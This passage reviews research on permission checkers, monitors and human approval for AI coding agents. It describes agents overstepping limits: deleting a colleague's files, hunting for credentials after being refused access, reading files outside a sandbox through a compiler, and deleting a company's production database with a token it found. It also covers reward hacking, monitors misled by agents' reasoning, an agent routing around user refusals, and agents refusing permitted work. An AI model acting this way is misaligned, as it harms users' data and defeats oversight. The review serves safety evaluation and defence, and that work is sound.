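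In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user, for instance, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) but had not mentioned force-pushing. The classifier also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

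Anthropic does not report how many misses it examined, and a majority of nine could be as few as five. But a second result also suggests that consent is the harder judgement. The classifier missed fewer dangerous actions when Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The lower miss rate for data leaks is also consistent with this, since few users ask an agent to send secrets to an unfamiliar address, so consent is seldom in question.

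The user's words can also lead a checker to allow a call. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, used an instruction in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to get Claude Code to propose particular calls. Auto mode blocked some of these calls. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried.

Anthropic published newer results in August 2026. In a study comparing auto mode with human reviewers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic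 had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

These results do not show that the 17% has fallen, because they come from different kinds of action. A third test from the same announcement is even weaker evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

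### Checkers in other products

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. Its checker, Auto-review, sees only the actions that the agent asks to take outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the checker approved 713 of the other 720.

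This arrangement sorts actions by how far their effects can reach. Fetching a web page needs review even if the purpose is only to read it, while deleting a file that the sandbox lets the agent change does not. The checker approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for auto mode, but its test cases were synthetic.

The coding tool Cursor has a checker that can open project files before it decides whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. The checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they do not give a miss rate. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the checker's decisions on a case were split, such as six allowed and four blocked,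 the cause was usually that the policy was unclear about what to do.

### Actions that broke unstated rules

Yang and colleagues tested whether unclear permission explains checkers' errors more generally. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 372 cases each (1,116 runs). In 128 cases, a user asked the agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches. The other 244 were banking and office-messaging tasks containing planted malicious instructions.

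For each task, the benchmark defines which objects the agent may change. Yang and colleagues counted an action as out of scope if it named any other object. This tests authorization, because deleting one person's file has the same kind of effect as deleting another's. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, all in the 128 operations tasks.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
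|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The rows can't be used to rank the checkers, since each checker judged its own agent's actions. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorized ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code did a little better, blocking 46% and 37%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test gives no good evidence that any of the checkers could tell out-of-scope actions from authorized ones.

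Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False blocks on 224 authorized actions from the other tasks rose from 23 to 134.

Agents overstepped more often when requests were vaguer. At most 3% of requests led to an out-of-scope action when the user named the target, compared with 31% to 75% when the user gave only a range of ticket numbers and did not say "my". *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar pattern in 69 families of operations tasks, where 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Vague targets made the agents' actions much worse, and hints about how much damage an action could do barely made them less likely to act.

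Yang and colleagues found that in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say whose files. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's, and the checker approves.

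It is debatable how far the checkers were at fault. Nobody had told them the rule, and a human reviewer with the same information might have approved some of the same actions, though a careful one would probably have asked whose files the user meant. The high miss rates reflect both bad judgement and the difference between what the benchmark's imaginary users wanted and what they wrote.

### Stating the scope

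Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to define the authorization scope by environment, owner and software component, without listing the permitted objects. For example, one sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to the component `auth`. They sent the same recorded actions back to each product's checker, with and without the sentence.

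| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's abstract gives these miss rates for the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but its detailed results give them for all 143. The range for Codex comes from two runs. The rates for the original requests differ from those in the first test because the checkers do not always repeat their decisions. Claude Code's checker, for example, missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Gomes and McPeak would expect such instability from an underspecified policy.

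With the scope stated, the checkers missed fewer unauthorized actions and also blocked fewer authorized ones. The drop in both errors matters because a checker can always reduce its misses by blocking more. The change in Codex's false-block rate narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other changes were significant.

Stating the scope had an even larger effect on the agents. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence in the request, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks ending in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

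Yang and colleagues derived the sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences contained exactly the rules needed to label the actions correctly. Real users would have to think of the rules themselves. The experiment shows that the checkers could apply most of the rules once they had them, but it did not test incomplete or mistaken rules.

Codex's checker rates authorization and risk separately, which helps explain its remaining errors. Under the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized. With the scope stated, it rated only 6 as authorized and 76 as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of the poorly authorized actions that it rated as high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. The checker allowed these actions despite their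 poor authorization ratings because the likely damage was modest.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and refuse permitted work because it looks risky. *SudoBench* (2026) gives agents pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Without information about authorization, the models could not tell the two requests apart. The models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They were right about both in 5.8%, leaving 4.6% in which they were wrong about both, so the correct results look like chance. Telling the models where an instruction came from raised their success from 6.2% to 49.6% on tasks where the answer depended on the source. But in 27% of the remaining failures, they refused because the material seemed sensitive, without mentioning whether the requester had permission.

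### Facts about the target

A checker may have the rule but lack the information to tell whether an action breaks it. For example, a command to cancel job 4817 does not show who owns the job. The agent may have looked up the owner earlier, but the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not receive the output of that lookup.

To measure how much such facts help, Yang and colleagues rebuilt Qwen Code's checking procedure to run with any model. They used nine models in ten configurations to judge the 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorized ones. The table gives miss rates for all ten configurations combined.

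| Information given to the checker | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus tool outputs and each target's current owner, status and other attributes | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, the extra facts reduced false blocks from 25% to 16% but left the miss rate about the same. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, does not help a checker that has no rule about colleagues' files. The results varied by model. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

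Once the scope was stated, the same facts removed most of the remaining misses, with the largest difference for cancelling jobs. With the rule but no outputs, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, slightly more than the 55% they missed without the rule. With both the rule and the outputs, they missed 4%.

Anthropic's August changes also combined rules with facts. Anthropic gave auto mode explicit rules about where different kinds of data may go, and the information it needed to apply them: whether a repository was public, private or trusted. The result from Yang and colleagues suggests that neither change would have achieved as much alone, though Anthropic did not test them separately.

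### When the command does not reveal its effect

It seems easier to judge whether an action deletes data or reads a credential than whether a user permitted it. Checkers judge such effects well when the tool call contains the necessary information. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 28 rules about properties such as permanently deleting data, reading credentials or sending work outside the project. The 2,643 synthetic tool calls included deliberately misleading ones, such as a dry run, a move to the trash, and a note that only quoted a deletion command.

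Even for effects, a short rule was not enough. With one-sentence definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 missed 10.7% of the hazards and flagged 77 of 252 harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, the model missed 1.8% of the hazards and flagged 12 of the harmless actions. All 23 models that Beno compared missed fewer hazards with the examples than without them. Three strong models kept nearly all of the gain when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary prose, so those models probably benefited from the clearer boundary rather than the format.

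Beno works for Agent Approve, which uses such rules in its product, and a language model wrote the test cases. The error rates also leave out cases that nobody could decide from the call alone. Those cases are common in real projects, because a short command can run a long program.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on commands whose effects depend on the project they run in. Its example is `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a project. A file called a Makefile determines what the command removes. In one project the command deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A checker that receives only the command has to treat both cases alike.

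Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, runs the command there with no network access, and records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason. In the terms used here, Caper turns every command into a probe that it can undo.

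To test Caper, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file that the user needs. Each task has a safe version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. The table compares the same model's results when it received different evidence.

| Evidence given to the checker | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
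|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects of commands made the checker more cautious but no better at recognising harmless ones. Observing the effects let it distinguish most dangerous tasks from their harmless counterparts. In one case, the checker blocked a database migration that also dropped three tables, after the report of its effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

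Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's own classifier model. In this setup, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper made the decisions inside Claude Code using the same model. The size of the gap is unsurprising because the benchmark is designed so that the answer cannot be determined from text alone. On 682 more varied tasks from another benchmark, SABER, the gap was smaller, with 14.8% ending in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper inside Claude Code.

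Running commands first has limits. Caper handles only shell commands, and it cuts off the network because it cannot undo an email or a change to a remote server. Observed effects also don't show an agent's purpose, since blocking a directory as a test would produce the same report as blocking it to protect a backup.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the most direct evidence of purpose that an overseer is likely to get. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that access to this reasoning often helps monitors substantially. It adds that the reasoning can omit what influenced a decision or justify the decision after the fact.

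In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a coding agent's reasoning helps a language model detect cheating. They collected 3,632 runs in which an agent passed a task's automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, and 2,352 legitimate runs. The same edit may be an honest repair or a way to fool the check, depending on the agent's purpose. The language model gave each run a suspicion score. It scored a random cheating run above a random legitimate one 97% of the time when given the agent's reasoning, and 92% of the time without it.

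That decline matters more than its size suggests, because an overseer cannot investigate every slightly suspicious run. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that, with false alarms held to 5%, the model caught only 44% of the cheating runs from tool calls and terminal output. A simpler and cheaper detector in the same paper depended even more on the agent's words, catching 83% of cheating runs with the full text and 9% with only the calls and terminal output.

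Experiments on question answering support the same conclusion, although the models in them did not use tools. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse with only a model's final answers than with its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models on questions with misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged that the hint had influenced it, the answer shown to the user left this out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the influence, so a monitor that read both would have found no sign of it.

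Reading a model's reasoning can also make a monitor worse. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that a small monitor sometimes approved rule violations after reading the model's reasoning, even though it had flagged the same violations without the reasoning. A stronger monitor rarely did this.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier similarly did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' outputs in its input. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own account of events more influence. Anthropic gives no figures, and because it added both kinds of text at once, either could have caused the decline.

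These findings are compatible if the monitors were checking for different things. A cheating agent's reasoning may reveal a plan that its actions conceal. An overeager agent usually has nothing to conceal, and may explain, sincerely and correctly, that deleting some branches will tidy up the project, but this does not show that the user agreed to the deletion. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore likely to help an overseer judge what it is trying to do, but may mislead them about what it is allowed to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend monitoring reasoning in addition to checking actions.

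### Effect, authorization and purpose

These checkers have to consider purpose because users tend to ask for a result, such as a tidy pull request, and leave the agent to choose the commands. The checker must then judge whether permission to pursue that result covers a particular effect, such as overwriting the project's history. The scope statements helped the checker by replacing much of that judgement with conditions on owner, environment and component, which it can check against the facts.

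Those conditions apply to information-gathering actions too. The 143 actions that Yang and colleagues counted as out of scope include a dry run, which only tests what a command would do, and two attempts to restart services that did not exist. None of the three changed anything, but they were out of scope because of the objects they named. Many users would not have minded the dry run. In the SABER benchmark, by contrast, an agent runs a project's script for checking its software dependencies. The script reads a file of credentials and tries to connect to outside servers, although the task sounds like pure information-gathering.

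If a permission depended on an agent's purpose, a checker would need to know that purpose. Suppose a user writes, "You may block access to the directory briefly to find out whether anything uses it, but not for any other reason." The agent running the test may then block access, but the one protecting the backup may not, even though their commands are identical. None of the scope statements contain such a condition, so the experiment does not show how reliably a checker could enforce one.

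## How well people approve or refuse agent actions

A person who clicks "approve" or "deny" does the same job as an automatic permission checker and can make the same two errors, misses and false blocks. Product data usually shows only how often people approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure shows whether users are careless. If one request in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approved everything without reading would still be right 99% of the time.

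Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

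*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without review. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make its effects clear. Some reports involved both problems. The reports leave out cases where a user refused in time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often users fail to stop harmful actions.

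### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic directly measured how often people approve dangerous commands in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

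The testers also caught little that auto mode missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so combining both sets of refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. Fatigue is the likely explanation if the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose. If testers who approved prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the planted command, part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

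The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, but can also face far more prompts in a working day. Anthropic describes the participants as "professional testers" in its text and as "paid developers" in its chart, as transcribed by Willison (2026). The announcement omits the testers' experience, the coding task, the list of commands, and how often testers refused harmless requests.

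Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have used manual approval for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common such harm is overall.

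These results appeared in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* promotes the feature partly on the grounds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The company also chose which results to publish, although it has published some judgements less favourable to auto mode. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison accepts that constantly asking users to confirm actions does not produce safe behaviour, but asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions.

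People clicking through prompts probably do worse than the classifier on obvious dangers, given the large gap between 13.6% and 89%. The exact human figure may be different for developers working on their own code.

### Independent experiments

People did better in two experiments without a company's product at stake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually allowed 40.3% of the excessive actions.

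Much of that figure comes from one action, calling the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant do this. Yan counted the call as excessive because nobody had asked for it, but many participants may have welcomed it. The miss rate without that action is 32.4%.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, so only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's restriction. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged six harmless and six forbidden requests.

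| Study | What people saw | Requests to refuse | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A permission prompt | 1 per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan | A plain description of each action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact tool call as well | 6 of 12 | 43.3% | 10.0% |
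| Hossain and colleagues | The call, the user's restriction and a full log | 6 of 12 | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 6 of 12 | 24.2% | 14.2% |

The participants and tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the frequency of bad requests may explain part of the gap. Someone who sees a bad request in every two or three decisions has good reason to keep looking for them. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic in that respect.

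People also miss problems when nobody has told them to look for any. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, such as a hiring assistant misled by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because participants were completing tasks with the agent's help rather than approving its calls one at a time.

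### Plans, histories and single steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. In Plan Mode, Claude sets out its intended actions before starting, and the user can edit the plan or reject it. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. A plan may also show the purpose of a step. In the example log, a plan might have shown whether the agent meant to put the moved folder back.

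The gap could arise even if users judged plans no more carefully than permission prompts. If they objected to 3% of steps and rejected any plan containing one they disliked, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39. Users may also reject a plan that contains nothing dangerous because they want a different design, and they lose little by doing so because no work has begun. They also see plans less often than permission prompts, and may ask for them mainly when a task matters. Anthropic has not reported whether users catch more dangerous steps in plans.

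Hossain and colleagues come closer to testing the value of context. People missed 43.3% of violations when they saw only the exact call, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's restriction and the log. The experiment added the restriction and the log together, so the restriction may have helped more than the log did. Linking the relevant steps lowered misses by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer misses to 3.8 points more). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people missed 7 of 30 cases whether or not the steps were linked.

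Context also takes time to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the linked steps. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take a developer 55 minutes.

A clear account of the agent's process can also reassure people when the agent's answer is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Of three experimental displays, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of that process. The researchers' final design helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

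*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as trick questions and bad default settings. Supervision helped avoid these designs, but it also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent had chosen and left them less aware of the manipulation.

### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

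Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if users paid less attention, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per action. If a new user's turns contained 10 actions each, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contained 30 actions each, interrupting 9% of turns would mean one per 333 actions. Anthropic does not report interruptions per action. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest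 tasks doubled, so the interventions may have fallen because less needed correcting.

Users mostly interrupt for mundane reasons. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the published categories do not show which ones. Planting dangerous actions in the sessions of both new and experienced users would show whether experienced users had shifted their attention or were paying less of it. Anthropic did not report the results of its detection test by user experience.

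Reviews of finished code suggest that people become somewhat less attentive as they review more of agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

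Yu and colleagues consider habit a better explanation than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But those reviewers could also have commented less because they found less to fix, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog.

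In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 developers who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The researchers warn that a system that learns from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

### Whether people judge what an action is for

Participants in these experiments decided whether to allow an action, whether an answer was correct, or whether something seemed wrong. None were asked whether an action was meant to gather information or to bring the goal closer, so there is no human error rate for Kirsh and Maglio's distinction in agent logs. The only available measure is how much people agreed with each other when labelling tools and steps.

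Yan's results do show how people treat some information-gathering actions. Of the 34 participants who decided on each action individually, 12 let the assistant read recent bank transactions, 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The group is small, but there is no sign that participants considered reading safe in itself. They approved the airport call, which also gathered information, far more often than any of the other six excessive actions.

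Developers seem to consider both what an action does and what data it involves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data. The survey also found that 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, a judgment that requires some idea of what the action is for.

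One interviewee responds to deletion requests by asking "why do you want to delete this?" The same person once refused several requests from Codex during debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For instance, an agent forbidden to open a password file may still look for the password elsewhere, unless the user forbids anything that requires the password.

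## Incidents in which searching or reading led to harm

Companies and users have described cases in which an agent's searching or reading led to harm. In some, the agent had no permission to search. In others it did, and the harm came from the read itself or from what the agent did with the result. An agent that opens one file after another looking for a password may change nothing, so a rule that allows every read would allow the whole search, as would a person who assumes that gathering information is safe.

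### Searching without permission

An agent in Anthropic's incident log met an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking the user for access, it began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) for other API tokens, the strings of characters that let a program use a service. Anthropic wants auto mode to block such a search because the tokens could be meant for a different task.

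The agent was doing the task until the error, and afterwards it was looking for a way around the refusal. An overseer who saw the tools' outputs could have known this at the first search, but one who saw only the calls would have had to rely on the search terms. Those terms can be innocent, since a developer fixing a login bug also searches the code for "token".

A search that turns up credentials can do harm even if the agent never uses them. Once a model has read an access token, it may copy the token into a log, a file or a later command. Anthropic has logged an incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

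Training can encourage this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but provided no username or password. These tasks rewarded agents for guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks that had not shown the problem in training. Every model tried to guess login credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. A password guess is a probe with an unusually large effect, because a correct guess logs the agent in.

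The same system card reports much lower rates of credential misuse in training. On a fixed set of tasks, a classifier that flags only clear cases found it in fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and never for Mythos 5.1. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, the rate was 0.43%, including attempts that the model abandoned. The rate in the test was 100% because every run began at a login screen with no password provided. Neither the test nor the training figures measure how often an agent will search for credentials in a developer's everyday work, which depends on how often it is refused access.

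Agents can also read forbidden files with tools that are not meant for reading. One of Anthropic's testing partners ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox during compilation, and it used them in its task. An overseer could have detected this only by examining the submitted code, because the call was an ordinary compile request. When the partner searched its older records, it found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

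Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the evaluation. That seems fair, although the same flaw could in theory have let the model run arbitrary code. The delay in finding the earlier case may be typical, because reading a file leaves it unchanged, whereas people soon notice when a database is missing.

### A sound search and the wrong target

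In another case from Anthropic's log, the agent was entitled to search:

1. The user told the agent to "cancel my job".
2. The agent asked the computing cluster which jobs were running.
3. It chose the job with the most similar name.
4. It tried to delete that job.

Between the query and the deletion, the agent went from finding a job to removing one. Its mistake was in choosing which job to delete, and that choice would not appear in a list of tool calls because it was not a tool call. An overseer could first have caught the mistake at step 4, by noticing that the user had never named this job. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the deletion are that the user may have meant a different job and that this one may have belonged to someone else.

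Anthropic's classifier does not receive tool outputs, so it cannot determine whether the agent took the job's identifier from the cluster's list or made it up.

Looking up the job's owner or asking the user might have prevented the error. The agent stopped gathering information too early, so an overseer who made lookups harder would probably see more mistakes of this kind. The same applies to what Anthropic calls honest mistakes, in which an agent wrongly believes that a shared resource exists only for testing or that a branch is its own.

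### Using access that a search turned up

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives the date as Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th. The same report gives this order of events:

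| Step | What the agent did | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes | Pragmatic | Not reported |
| 2 | Decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage | No call | None |
| 3 | Searched the code and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task | Epistemic | Read-only |
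| 4 | Used the token to delete the volume, which held the production data and recent backups | Pragmatic | State-changing |

If this order is right, the agent's purpose changed at step 2, when it made no call. In that case, the search for a token was the first sign of trouble an overseer could have seen in the calls. It resembles the credential search in Anthropic's log, except that the PocketOS agent had already decided on a deletion.

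However, the agent may have thought of deleting the volume only after it found the token, and its search and deletion would have been the same either way. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. Crane's subtitle is "It Confessed in Writing", but Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything".

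According to The Verge, PocketOS had also not realised that the token allowed this kind of access. A reviewer who was equally unaware might well have approved the search, and nobody could have been expected to step in during the nine seconds the deletion reportedly took.

The damage was less permanent than the first reports suggested. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Crane refers to a "30-hour timeline", which may not mean the length of the outage.

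Evaluators have also seen agents use access they came across. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 the information-gathering task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Socket's *UK Cyber Test* describes how the agent in one run left a GitHub token in a public place, where agents in other runs found it and took control of the account. An overseer of one of those later runs could first have detected the problem when the agent used a credential that nobody had given it.

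The share of 9 in 43 is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the task called for hacking.

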